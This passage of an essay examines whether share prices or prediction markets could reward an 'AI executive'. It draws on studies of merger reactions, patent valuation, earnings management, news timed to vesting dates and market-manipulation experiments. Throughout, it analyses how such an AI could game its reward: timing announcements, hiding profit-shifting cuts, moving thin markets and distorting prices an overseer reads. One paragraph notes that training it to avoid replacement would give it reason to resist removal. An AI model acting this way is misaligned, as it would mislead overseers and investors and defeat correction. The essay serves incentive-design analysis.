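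A more serious objection is that traders often see a deal coming, so the price already reflects part of their judgment before the three-day measurement begins. Irani (2021), in *The real merger gains correcting for anticipation bias*, argues that the usual method substantially underestimates gains from mergers for this reason. Ben-David and colleagues tried to allow for this by starting the measurement 41 days before the announcement, and separately by removing deals that the press had already discussed. Neither changed the result. These checks would still miss cases where traders had expected for years that a company would make acquisitions.

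Other researchers have kept using the share-price reaction but tried to separate its components. According to EventStudyTools' *Event Studies in M&A Research*, Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov found in 2025 that the average reaction of buyers' share prices had stayed nearly constant for 40 years only because two changes offset each other. The part that reflects gains common to bidders rose by as much as five percentage points, while the part specific to the individual bidder fell. If this separation works, an overseer could base rewards on the common part alone, but would have to rely on a statistical model of bidders as well as the price.

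### Managers who listen to the market

If a market reaction contains information that managers lack, they should do better by taking it into account. Earlier studies disagreed on whether they do. In the data of Ben-David and colleagues, managers respond only slightly. A reaction one percentage point worse is associated with an increase of about 0.05 percentage points in the chance of withdrawal.

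The study also estimated what listening is worth, using each buyer's share returns over the following five years relative to similar companies.

| Market's reaction to the deal | Buyer completed it | Buyer withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Among the worst 30% | −15% | −35% |
| Among the best 30% | −1% | −16% |

A buyer that followed the market's reaction would withdraw from the badly received deal and complete the well-received one. Withdrawing from the first is associated with a return 20 points lower, and completing the second with a return 15 points higher, for a combined loss of 5 points. The same calculation for the simple model gives a gain of 21 points.

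These figures probably reflect differences between completed and withdrawn deals more than the value of advice. Buyers that withdrew did worse in both rows, perhaps because companies in trouble are more likely to abandon a deal, and regulators or the target's shareholders stopped some of the others. Of the simple model's 21 points, 18 come from comparing completed and withdrawn deals among those the model favoured. This is another form of the conditional-price problem, because the returns of buyers that withdrew aren't what other buyers would have earned by withdrawing. The table doesn't support cancelling every deal that investors dislike, but it can't reliably measure the effect of doing so.

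If managers listen to the market, this could also hide how well it judges deals. When they cancel or repair the deals that traders dislike, the remaining deals will turn out better than the reaction implied, just as a share price stays high when traders expect a board to correct mistakes. But managers respond so weakly that this is unlikely to explain a correlation near zero.

In a summary of *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation* for directors and lawyers, Ben-David warns that pay linked to share performance around deals may "risk rewarding noise rather than skill". He suggests judging managers by operating results, which is sensible for a human executive who stays for ten years but doesn't help with an AI executive that needs a reward now. An overseer could use the simple model's prediction as a reward, but the model was fitted to deals in which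 nobody was trying to score well on it. An AI executive could choose the form of payment that the model scores highest without making the deal any better.

### Patents

Kogan and colleagues used share prices for a similar purpose with more success, at least on average. The US patent office announces new patents every Tuesday. For 1.8 million patents granted between 1926 and 2010, the researchers measured how the owner's share price moved from the Tuesday of the announcement to that Thursday.

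Share prices rose sharply after a few patent grants. Shares of the biotechnology company Genex rose 67% more than the market after it received a patent on a type of protein, and Amazon gained $900 million in value after it received one on recommending products from the contents of a shopping cart. But most grants had no visible effect on share prices. Patent grants increased the variance of three-day returns by only about 1.5%.

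Kogan and colleagues assumed that a patent can't have negative value and that all other news is equally likely to be good or bad, then estimated each patent's effect from the share return. The estimates are much smaller than the returns. Excluding the most extreme 1% at each end, raw returns ranged from about −10% to +11%, while the estimated effects ranged from 0.11% to 1.07%. Even a company whose shares fell 10% that week gets a small positive value for its patent.

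The estimates do contain information. Patents with higher estimated values received more citations from later patents, and this relation disappeared when the researchers gave every patent a random date within the same year, in 500 trials. Companies with more valuable patents also grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in the value of a company's patents was associated with 4.6% higher profits for that company after five years, while the same increase among its competitors was associated with 3.8% lower profits.

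Much of this, however, comes from comparing different companies. In the widest comparison, one more citation was associated with a 3.2% higher patent value. Among patents that the same company received in the same year, the difference was only 0.1%. Adding company size to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 21% to 71%, because the method multiplies a small percentage by the value of the whole company. The 0.1% figure is the relevant one for an overseer comparing two inventions from one AI executive.

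*Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) finds that the shrinking makes valuable patents look less valuable than they are and weak ones more valuable, and that it understates the difference between groups. The paper therefore recommends using raw returns to compare groups, such as patents from large and small teams. In its data, raw returns were consistent with earlier findings that patents from large teams and patents based on science are worth more. This is the best support in the patent literature for the idea that noisy reactions are right on average. When the paper used raw returns to predict what later happened to individual patents, the relations had the expected direction but were small and imprecise.

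In a master's thesis, Lu (2019) found no significant rise in share prices after patent grants, even on average, and concluded that noise probably swamps the effect of a single patent.

An overseer could shrink an AI executive's rewards in the same way, which would stop it from learning too much from one lucky week. Assuming that the value can't be negative is reasonable for a patent, but it would be a serious mistake for decisions in general, because an AI executive that earned at least a small reward for every project would start as many as it could.

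### Research that takes years to pay

Long-term decisions can also go wrong if traders misjudge how well a company turns spending into results, and averaging won't reveal this error at the time. Cohen, Diether and Malloy (2012), in *Misvaluing Innovation*, tested whether traders make this mistake with research spending. They used eight years of records to estimate each company's "ability", meaning how strongly its sales growth had followed its research spending from one to five years earlier. They then compared companies that spent equally heavily on research but differed in ability.

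From 1980 to 2009, shares of companies with high research ability beat those of companies with low research ability by 0.93% a month, or just over 11% a year, after allowing for four common influences on share returns. The high-ability companies also later produced more patents and more new products. Most of the gain in their share prices came in the first year and didn't reverse in the next two, so traders seem to have undervalued good research and then corrected the mistake.

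The result is fairly fragile because it is 2.3 standard errors from zero and the main high-ability portfolio held only about ten companies in an average month. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain, Japan and Germany combined, and in American data from 1974 to 1980, which makes a chance result less likely.

Patterns like this tend to weaken once they are public. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) studied 97 published predictors of share returns and found returns 26% lower outside the original data and 58% lower after publication. If research ability followed the average decline after publication, the 11% would have fallen to about 5%, but its actual decline could be larger or smaller.

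An AI executive rewarded on this quarter's share price would earn too little for good research if traders take a year to notice it. A reward covering two years would include most of the price correction. The mispricing was also smaller at companies that told investors more about their expected earnings, so an overseer might reduce it by publishing the AI executive's research record.

Traders can also price shares too high. Dong, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2017), in *Stock Market Overvaluation, Moon Shots, and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies with overvalued shares spend more on research. Part of the effect comes from companies being able to sell new shares at a high price, but more of it comes from managers giving optimistic investors what they want. Training an AI executive on the share price would push it to do what those investors want too. This may not always be bad, since the overvalued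 companies also produced more inventions, and more original ones.

### An accurate price and an accurate reaction

Share prices can still be roughly right overall. *The Stock Market Valuation of Research and Development Expenditures* (Chan, Lakonishok and Sougiannis, 1999) found that companies that do research have on average earned the same share returns as companies that don't. If traders had consistently overvalued or undervalued research, the returns should have differed. But traders can value research correctly on average and still fail to tell good research from bad.

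A share's price can be wrong while its reaction to a decision is right, and vice versa. Suppose a share is worth $80 but trades at $100 for years. If the 17-cent project raises it to $100.17, the reaction is right, because the $20 error is in both prices and cancels when the overseer subtracts one from the other. Another share might be priced accurately, trading within a few dollars of its $100 value every day. But if its error moves from +$1 to −$1 on the day of the project, the reaction is wrong by $2, almost twelve times the project's value.

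An overseer who rewards daily or quarterly price changes needs the market to react accurately, or at least with errors that average out. The acquisition records are the most direct evidence on this, and they suggest that even average reactions are unreliable. The patent records are more encouraging, perhaps because the patent office decides on grants and follows a fixed schedule, so a grant reveals less about why the company acted.

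Rewarding an AI executive on the share price at the end of a long period works only if the price is accurate on that date. In the acquisition study, five-year share returns had correlations of 0.22 to 0.26 with write-offs and profits, while the three-day reaction had almost none. But by then the write-offs and profits have mostly appeared, so the overseer could use them directly. Noise also builds up over the period. Daily swings of 2% amount to about 32% a year, so if an AI executive added 5% a year more than traders expected, it would take around 160 years of company records to put that gain two standard errors above zero. That is too long for a single board deciding whether to keep its AI executive, although a developer with 160 companies could collect the records in a year.

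Big decisions are easier to judge from share prices. If replacing the executive would add $5 to a $100 share, the price would move two and a half times as much as on an ordinary day, and traders' views of the company as a whole would be what the board wants to know.

A pair of conditional markets, like those Hanson proposed for chief executives, can work even when the overall share price is inaccurate or other news arrives the same day, because a lawsuit or a change in interest rates moves both prices. If the markets open after the proposal is public, the news that the AI executive wants to buy a rival also moves both prices, which removes much of the error that Ben-David and colleagues found. Selection bias in the decision itself remains, and traders might not bother to price the two shares to within a few cents of each other. No listed company appears to have run such a pair of markets,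 so company records can't show whether traders would.

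## Company records of executives who influence the price that pays them

Many companies already pay their chief executive largely in shares, and the chief executive decides much of what traders hear about the company and when. Human executives are therefore the closest observed comparison to an AI executive whose reward is a price it can affect. In the records of acquisitions and patents, the main problem was that traders judged single decisions poorly. Records of executives about to sell their own shares can show what happens when the decision-maker also gains from the traders' mistakes.

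### Shifting profit forward when nobody is fooled

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that an efficient stock market doesn't necessarily remove the temptation to inflate profits. Some economists have argued that it does, because if nobody can consistently fool traders, a manager who wants a high share price should simply run the company well.

In Stein's model, a company's natural profit has a permanent part, which drifts up or down over the years, and a temporary part, which lasts one year. Traders see only the total, so they treat a fraction α₀ of any surprise as lasting. The manager can raise this year's profit by "borrowing" an amount b from next year's, for example by cutting customer service, and traders can't see how much was borrowed. The first dollar borrowed costs the company $1 next year plus the ordinary return r. Each further dollar costs more,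 because the manager gives up better and better investments.

The manager owns shares, sells a fraction π of them at this year's price and keeps the rest. An extra dollar of profit every year is worth 1/r dollars today, so a surprise of one dollar this year raises the company's market value by α₀/r. The manager borrows until the last dollar costs the company this much next year:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

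Suppose r is 8%, the manager sells 10% of the shares, and traders treat 20% of a surprise as lasting. Then c′(b) = 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.50, so the manager will give up to $1.50 next year to report $1 more now. The owners want every investment that returns more than 8%, but the manager will cut hidden investments that return up to 50%. If the manager didn't care about the current price, π would be zero and the limit would be $1.08, which is what the owners want.

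Suppose this leads the manager to borrow $20 million every year, with the cost of each successive dollar rising steadily from $1.08 to $1.50. At an average of $1.29 per dollar, the company gives up $25.8 million the following year. If its natural profit is $200 million, it reports 200 + 20 − 25.8 = $194.2 million. Traders know what managers do, so they add back $5.8 million and correctly conclude that natural profit is $200 million. The company still loses $4.2 million a year beyond the ordinary return on $20 million.

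The manager can't easily stop borrowing. In the first year without it, the company still bears the cost of the previous year's borrowing, so it reports a profit of $174.2 million. Traders add back the usual $5.8 million and conclude that natural profit has dropped to $180 million. They expect a fifth of the $20 million drop, or $4 million a year, to last, which lowers the company's market value by $4 million/0.08 = $50 million. The price recovers when the next year's profit is reported, but by then the manager has sold shares at the low price.

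Training could lead an AI executive to behave the same way without any plan to deceive. Its reward would fall if it borrowed a little less than traders expected and rise if it borrowed a little more, until borrowing another dollar cost too much. An overseer who checked for overpriced shares would find none. This is a problem for the best theoretical argument for the proposal, that an accurate price lets an agent with a short horizon make good long-term decisions. That argument holds only if the price would be accurate whatever the agent did, but in Stein's model the price is accurate only if the agent does what traders expect.

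Stein treats a higher π as a shorter horizon. As π approaches 1, the cost the manager will accept grows without limit, because someone who sells every share this year bears none of next year's loss. An AI executive rewarded only on this year's closing price would be in the same position. An executive whose rewards covered all later years and added up to the real profit would have no reason to borrow.

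The waste also depends on traders not seeing the cuts. They can see a cancelled factory in the accounts, but they can't easily tell whether a company has raised its prices in a way that will lose it market share later. Developers could publish far more of an AI executive's spending than companies publish now, but traders would still have to work out its purpose. The incentive is weaker in young companies, where this year's profit is a poor guide to the future. The manager in the example would give up $1.20 instead of $1.50 if α₀ were zero, and $2.70 if it were one.

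Stein's model also implies that traders can welcome a company's new projects even when the company is neglecting the long term. A manager who accepts only projects that return more than 50% will announce only excellent ones, so traders ought to be pleased. This weakens the argument, made by some economists, that traders' usual approval of investment announcements is evidence that companies aren't neglecting the long term. An overseer could see the share price rise after every project an AI executive announced and learn nothing about the good projects it had turned down.

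### Sale dates fixed years in advance

It is harder to show that real executives behave like this. If a chief executive sells shares just after good news, the planned sale may have prompted the news, or the executive may have taken advantage of it. Vesting dates, when executives become free to sell shares or options the board granted earlier, help to separate these explanations. Boards set the dates about three years ahead on average, when they can't know which month will bring good news. If companies act differently in the months when shares vest, the coming sale is a likely cause.

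Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018) studied 337,547 news releases in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*. Executives sold shares in 57% of the months in which shares vested. In months when executives could expect to sell, their companies released 0.57 more news items whose timing the companies controlled, such as product announcements, which was 20% above the average. Companies released less of this news in the month before and the month after, so they seem to have moved some of it. Only positive news increased. The amount of news with a fixed date, such as annual meetings, didn't change.

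One such news item in a vesting month came with an abnormal return of 0.40% over 16 days and 0.25% over 31 days. Executives next sold shares a median of five days after news released around a vesting date. On a $100 share, 0.40% is 40 cents, more than twice what the good $100 million project should add. The effect may be smaller in a company worth $50 billion, but choosing the date of an announcement is much easier than finding a project worth $85 million. If the overseer reads the price on known dates, training will favour timing announcements over finding good projects.

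This timing was worth about $21,000 a year to the average executive, and it mostly hurt people who traded or made plans before the delayed news came out. Edmans and colleagues don't claim that it seriously harms shareholders.

Changing what the company does can cost far more. An earlier study with a similar method, by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, found that investment grew more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares were vesting. Stein's model predicts this, but slower growth can also be sensible if the company was investing too much. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) therefore examines share buybacks and acquisitions, two decisions whose results could be tracked, in American companies from 2006 to 2015. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the value of vesting shares and options.

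| | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual chance in a given month | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| Change in that chance | +1.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Change in return relative to the market, first year after | −0.44 points | −0.25 points |
| Change in return relative to the market, second year after | −0.44 points | −0.24 points |

Later returns are an unusually good measure of a buyback. If a company buys its own shares at $100 and they then do badly, it paid too much, whatever caused the fall, and the owners who kept their shares bear the loss. Later returns are a weaker measure of an acquisition, because a company's shares fall for many reasons over two years. All 12 of the study's main estimates of returns after acquisitions were negative, but only five were statistically significant. Consistent with this, write-offs over four years were 0.38 percentage points higher, compared with an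 average of 15% of the value of the deals.

In the two days after announcing a buyback, the executives sold shares of their own worth 0.008% of the company on average, compared with 0.003% in the two days before. These sales are awkward to explain, because a chief executive who thinks the shares are cheap enough for the company to buy shouldn't be selling them.

Executives can sell their shares before the outcome of an acquisition is known, as they did at Bazaarvoice, a software company that bought its main rival, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Edmans and colleagues quote internal messages in which executives looked forward to having "literally, no other competitors". Bazaarvoice's shares rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million worth. In January 2013 the Department of Justice brought an antitrust case that forced Bazaarvoice to give up PowerReviews, and the shares fell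 below $7.

Traders in Stein's model aren't fooled by this, but real traders apparently are, since vesting schedules predicted returns years later. Edmans and colleagues suggest that the schedules are hard to reconstruct and that most attention goes to how much executives earn. They also cite a 2009 study of companies that narrowly beat or missed analysts' profit forecasts. Shares in companies that beat them with the help of low spending on research or advertising, or flattering accounting, did 2% to 4% better at first than shares in companies that missed while doing the opposite, but 15% to 41% worse over the next three years. An AI executive could therefore do the damage in Stein's model and also be rewarded too highly for it.

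Because vesting dates are scheduled, this month's good news is unlikely to have caused the sale, but vesting still isn't random. The dollar value of vesting shares rises with the share price, so it is highest in large companies that have recently done well. The study allowed for this by also comparing returns with those of similar companies. Shares also tend to vest on the anniversary of the grant, which might fall in a busy month every year. When the researchers dropped all months without vesting, which made up more than 85% of the sample, the link with buybacks remained, as did most of the link with acquisitions.

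The studies compare months with more and less pressure to sell, so they can't show whether paying executives in shares is a mistake. An executive with no interest in the share price might waste money in other ways.

The effects are also small. By the study's rough estimate, the boost from announcing a buyback was worth about $58,000 a year to the average chief executive, and the boost from an acquisition about $29,000. But these executives also held shares they couldn't sell yet, and they had to worry about their reputations and their boards. An AI executive trained on the price alone would lack most of those restraints, and training would reinforce the habit of boosting the price over thousands of decisions, so the records are a better guide to the direction of the incentive than to its size.

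### Fixing the outcome

An executive who controls the event that a contract depends on can determine its outcome without misleading anyone. Near the end of a quarterly call with investors on October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had been "a little distracted" by a prediction market on what Coinbase would say during the call, according to DL News. He then read out the terms Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3.

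People had bet on Kalshi and Polymarket on whether those words would be said on the call, and the contracts paid out as "yes". Polymarket's rules counted a word if anybody on the call said it. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the bets at $84,000 across both platforms, while CryptoSlate gives about $84,000 for Kalshi alone and roughly $4,000 for Polymarket.

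Armstrong wrote later that it happened spontaneously, when a colleague posted a link in a chat. A spokesperson told Legal Sports Report that Coinbase bans staff from betting on markets about the company, and there appears to be no public evidence that anyone there had bet.

The sums were trivial, but the case matters because Armstrong himself made "yes" the right answer, so the prices ended up correct. An overseer who looked for manipulation by checking whether prices later proved wrong would have found none.

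If a contract pays when a project earns at least $400 million in year 10, the overseer wants the AI executive to influence the outcome by running the project well. But the AI executive could reach the same figure more easily by booking another division's sales under the project, or by pushing some of the project's costs into year 11, as Stein's manager would. So the contract has to depend on something that is about as hard to fake as to achieve. Anyone can say five words, but cash from outside customers, counted over several years by an outside auditor, is much harder to produce without a good project.

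American regulators have started to treat a trader's control over the outcome as a danger in itself. In July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission settled its first case of prediction-market manipulation. It found that George Santos, a former congressman, had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his attendance. He had to return $17,569.98 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay off the markets the commission regulates for three years.

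In September the commission's staff told exchanges to presume that contracts on one person's words or attendance are open to manipulation (Randall, 2026, *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*). The staff will consider whether legal or professional duties deter that person, whether others could pressure them, whether the public can verify what they did, and whether the exchange has suitable controls. In November Kalshi paused its contracts on President Trump's words after an order from the commission, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*.

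A good auditor could verify the outcome of a contract on an AI executive's project. Deterrence against manipulation would still be weak, because the legal duties belong to the people around the AI executive and not to the system itself.

### Which remedies need a person

Companies have tried to write pay contracts that reduce what executives gain from a temporary rise in the share price. The simplest change is to base pay on an average price. If news lifts the shares by 40 cents for 16 trading days and the effect then vanishes, it adds only about 5 cents to a six-month average. But the misleading announcement that raised the price by $5 for six quarters could still add the full $5.

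Longer holding periods cover more of these cases. In 2018, Britain's corporate governance code raised the minimum period before executives' shares vest from three years to five. The next year, the Council of Institutional Investors, an American group, recommended vesting that might start after five years and finish after ten, even if the executive has left by then.

Edmans, Gabaix, Sadzik and Sannikov (2012) worked out the theory of such a contract in *Dynamic CEO Compensation*. The company puts the executive's pay into a locked account, partly in its own shares and partly in cash, and adjusts the mix so the executive always has enough at stake. The executive can withdraw the money only gradually, continuing after retirement, so if they raise the price just before leaving, it has time to fall.

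The award that Tesla's shareholders approved for Elon Musk in November 2025 uses several of these terms. It offers up to about 424 million shares in 12 parts. For each part, Tesla must reach a target market value, which rises from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last. Tesla has to reach the target on both a 30-day and a six-month average, so a brief surge in the price earns Musk nothing. It also has to meet an operating goal, such as delivering 20 million vehicles or having a million robotaxis in service. Musk must stay for at least seven and a half years from the grant before any of the shares vest, and shares he has earned lose value if the price falls before they vest.

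Because Tesla's award pays out in fixed steps of market value, a small rise in the average stock price can earn a whole part of the award when the company is just below $2 trillion. Just above that, the next part is $500 billion away. An AI executive trained on steps like these would gain most from hype when the price was just below a step, so an overseer should reward price changes in proportion to their size. The award's operating goals guard against a stock price that rises on talk alone. A company can also reach a delivery target by cutting its product prices too far, but Tesla's award includes profit goals that limit this.

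Averaging and longer periods would also work on an AI executive, because they change the number it receives and don't depend on it fearing anything, but they delay training. In their buyback study, Edmans and colleagues suggest banning executives from selling for a short time after a buyback. An overseer could similarly postpone the next price reading until the immediate effect has faded.

An overseer could also choose the dates of the price readings at random and keep them secret, which is impossible with human executives who choose when to sell. The AI executive then couldn't time its good news to a reading. Each reading would still have to close one period and open the next. Secret dates wouldn't help against hidden cuts or a falsehood that lasts for years.

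Pay that vests after departure is harder to copy for an AI executive. It works for human executives because they still want the money after they retire. Once developers have replaced an AI system and stopped training it, a later fall in the share price can't change it. If they could trace the fall to particular decisions, they could correct the rewards in their stored records of those decisions and train its successor on the corrected records. The successor might learn from the mistake, but the earlier system would have had no reason to avoid it unless its training had made it care about rewards that arrive after it is gone.

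American listed companies must take back pay that executives earned on misstated accounts in the three years before a correction, including pay based on the share price, whether or not the executive was to blame. The no-blame rule suits an AI executive well, because nobody would have to prove what it intended. But while the prospect of losing $1 million gives a person a reason to behave now, taking back an AI system's reward is just another training update, which works only while the system is still learning.

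Fines and trading bans deter human executives because they have money and careers to lose. If an AI executive misleads traders, a court can punish the company or the developer, which gives them a reason to watch the system closely but doesn't directly deter the system. Developers could try to create a similar deterrent by training the system to avoid being replaced, but the risk would outweigh the benefit, because the system would then have a reason to resist an overseer who wants to remove it.

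## Experiments on moving market prices by trading

Executives can raise a price through announcements or by shifting profit between years, but anyone with money can also raise it by buying. If an AI executive's reward depends on a contract that trades at 50 cents, a purchase that pushes the price to 55 cents raises the reward by 5 cents until other traders push the price back down. Researchers can measure how long that takes by making random trades and tracking the price afterward.

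### Random bets in 817 markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the first large experiment of this kind on Manifold, the play-money site that also hosted the two-coin market. They chose 817 markets on subjects such as elections, wars, sport and progress in AI. In each market, they chose at random whether to buy "yes" contracts until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy "no" contracts until it fell by 5 points, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

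The average prices of the "yes" and "no" groups were 10 points apart at first. The gap fell to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day figure is uncertain by about 2.7 points either way, but it suggests that two months after a bet moved a price by 5 points, nearly 3 points of the change remained. Averaging the price over 30 days, as Tesla's award for Musk does, would have removed only about a quarter of the effect.

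These markets were small, with 27 traders on average. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money to move by 5 points. Users could convert 200 units into a $2 charity donation. The result therefore can't show how easily someone could move the share price of a $50 billion company. It is more relevant to a contract on a single project, which might also have few traders.

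In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi found that the effect also occurred with real money. They bet in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, spending an average of $15.72 per market to move each price up or down by 4 points. The gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank from 8 points to 4.6 in six days. It closed faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were busier, but the sample is too small to be sure.

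In their model, traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they don't push a price all the way back. Suppose 11 traders put the chance of an event at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and the price has settled at 50 cents. An outsider then buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 55 cents. The traders respond by buying fewer "yes" contracts or more "no" contracts, which lowers the price. In simulations, it went only 40% of the way back to 50 cents. With 61 traders, each with the same budget as before, it went 82% of the way.

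The second reason is that traders may treat the price as evidence. When the 11 simulated traders gave the price a weight of 60% and their own opinion 40%, the price went only 26% of the way back. When they believed the price completely, it didn't go back at all.

The real markets differed roughly as the model predicts. The table shows how much of the original gap had disappeared after a week.

| Feature of the market | Markets with more of it | Markets with less of it |
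|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading so far | 31% | 19% |
| Same question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% (yes) | 23% (no) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign these features at random, so something else about the busier markets may explain the pattern. If the Metaculus difference is real, an overseer could make a contract harder to manipulate by publishing an independent forecast next to it.

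### Earlier field experiments

Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that such effects disappear within hours. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on racehorses, cancelled them, and compared each horse with another at similar odds. The bets moved the odds before he cancelled them, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Some bettors seem to have treated the large bets as information, while others didn't. Racetracks favour quick corrections because the same kind of event happens many times a day and bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be.

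In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) report 11 trades that one of them made on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, before the 2000 presidential election. They used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to favour. The trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. On average, they raised the price by 4% in the first half hour. Half of that rise disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

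The Iowa Electronic Markets ran one market on who would win the most votes and another on the candidates' vote shares. When the experimenter traded in only one, the price in the other hardly moved, which suggests that traders didn't mistake his trades for news. When he traded in both, as someone with real inside information would, the effect on prices lasted about a day. The second case is closer to an AI executive's situation, because traders would expect the AI to have inside information.

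The Iowa and Manifold results can be reconciled. The Iowa election markets had about a thousand active investors, who could also check prices against opinion polls, while a typical Manifold market in the experiment had a few dozen traders and often no outside forecast. Eleven trades are also too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks, because ordinary price changes soon hide it.

The size of a price change may also affect how long it lasts. Rhode and Strumpf describe a sale on the exchange TradeSports in October 2004 that drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. The price recovered within minutes, presumably because 10 was obviously wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi think the effects of their own bets lasted partly because a 5-point change left the price looking plausible.

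This could be a serious problem for an AI executive's reward, which depends on small price changes. Pushing the share price up by 17 cents would raise the reward as much as the good $100 million project would. But the shares move by about $2 on an ordinary day, so traders would struggle to notice the push and would have little reason to correct it.

Even a price that recovers quickly can mislead an overseer who looks at the wrong moment. The TradeSports seller spent about $20,000 and got national press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost about $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf don't know whether publicity was the aim. They had the same difficulty with New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, where newspapers often accused the parties of rigging the odds. Prices usually returned to near their earlier level within days. But when they included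 races for governor and mayor, the odds were still higher than before five days after alleged Democratic attempts to rig them.

### Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

In a laboratory, researchers can pay some traders to distort a price and then compare the price with the true value. Hanson, Oprea and Porter did this in a 2006 study of a share that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it wouldn't pay and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew which way these traders were pushing and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

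Oprea, Porter and colleagues tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watch the price, as an overseer might, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* Observers had to guess whether a share was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a particular answer, and they tried to move prices towards it, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than without manipulators.

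In both experiments, manipulators who traded at bad prices lost their own money. Several manipulators also shared a goal, so each could leave the expensive trading to the others. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed both restraints. Eight ordinary traders each received a hint, correct two times in three, about whether a share would pay 100 or 0. In 16 of the 20 trading periods, they faced a single manipulator, who knew the answer and held a third of the market's cash. The manipulator earned nothing from trading and was paid only according to how much forecasters watching the market put on the wrong answer.

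Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the value implied by all eight hints was 0.69. It was 0.59 in a version where the ordinary traders had extra cash. With manipulators it was 0.02, so the price was useless as a guide to what the traders knew.

Deck and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for the market, and they ran only one session of each version, so another group of traders might have done better. But their manipulator, who knew more than the other traders, had plenty of money and didn't care about trading losses, is the closest laboratory equivalent of an AI executive. More encouragingly for an overseer, the manipulators mainly affected completed trades, and the offers that nobody had yet accepted still contained useful information. However, a system trained against an overseer who read those offers might learn to distort them as well.

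In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan gave the manipulators less power and studied how decision-makers responded to the prices. Eight people traded three contracts, one for each possible state of the world, and four managers then voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points if the group chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if it chose a wrong one, and gained 100 if it kept the status quo. In some rounds, two of the traders earned 1,000 points if the managers chose one particular wrong policy.

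The contract for the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets without manipulators. With manipulators, that share fell to 75% if everyone knew they were present, and to 68% if people knew only that there was a 50% chance they were. Even at 68%, a group that always followed the highest price would have averaged 0.68 × 400 − 0.32 × 400 = 144 points, more than the 100 points from ignoring the market.

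The managers did worse than that because they often didn't trust the prices. When manipulators were active, the managers earned less on average than if they had always kept the status quo. When there were no manipulators but the managers thought there might be, the prices were still reliable, yet the managers gave up 37% of what they could have gained. A board that suspects its AI executive of influencing a market could likewise lose much of the benefit of using the market's prices, even if the executive has done nothing.

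### How a manipulator could make prices better

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that the possibility of manipulation can make prices more accurate on average. If a contract is worth 60 cents and a manipulator buys it at 70, the seller can expect to make 10 cents. The chance of such profits gives traders more reason to find out what the contract is worth.

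Their model adapts one by the economist Albert Kyle, in which informed traders hide among people who trade for other reasons. In the basic version, if N traders know a contract's value, each can expect to earn:

profit = σ_v σ_u / [(N + 1)√N]

Here σ_v is the standard deviation of the contract's value, given what the public knows, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the net number of contracts that uninformed people buy or sell. The price reduces the public's uncertainty, measured as variance, by a fraction N/(N + 1). That fraction doesn't depend on σ_u, because informed traders trade more when uninformed people do.

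Suppose a contract's payment rises with a project's profit, σ_v is 20 cents, σ_u is 1 million contracts, and researching the project properly costs a trader $150,000. A single informed trader would earn only $100,000, so nobody does the research. If a manipulator's unpredictable trades then raise σ_u to 4 million, two traders can do the research and earn about $189,000 each before paying for it. A third would reduce that to about $115,000 each, which is less than the research costs. With two informed traders, the price removes two thirds of the uncertainty, up from none.

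The manipulator's trades have this effect only to the extent that others can't predict them. If everyone knows that the manipulator wants the price to be 10 cents too high, they adjust what they are willing to pay. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the average price that the manipulator wants has no effect on the market price. The difference between what the manipulator wants and what traders expected does affect it, and this difference can be positive or negative.

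Hanson explains in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, that a manipulator who buys more does raise the price once everyone else has decided how to trade. But because other traders have prepared for manipulation, the price is more accurate on average across the goals the manipulator might have had. He adds that the theory rests on assumptions and that the experiments don't cover every case.

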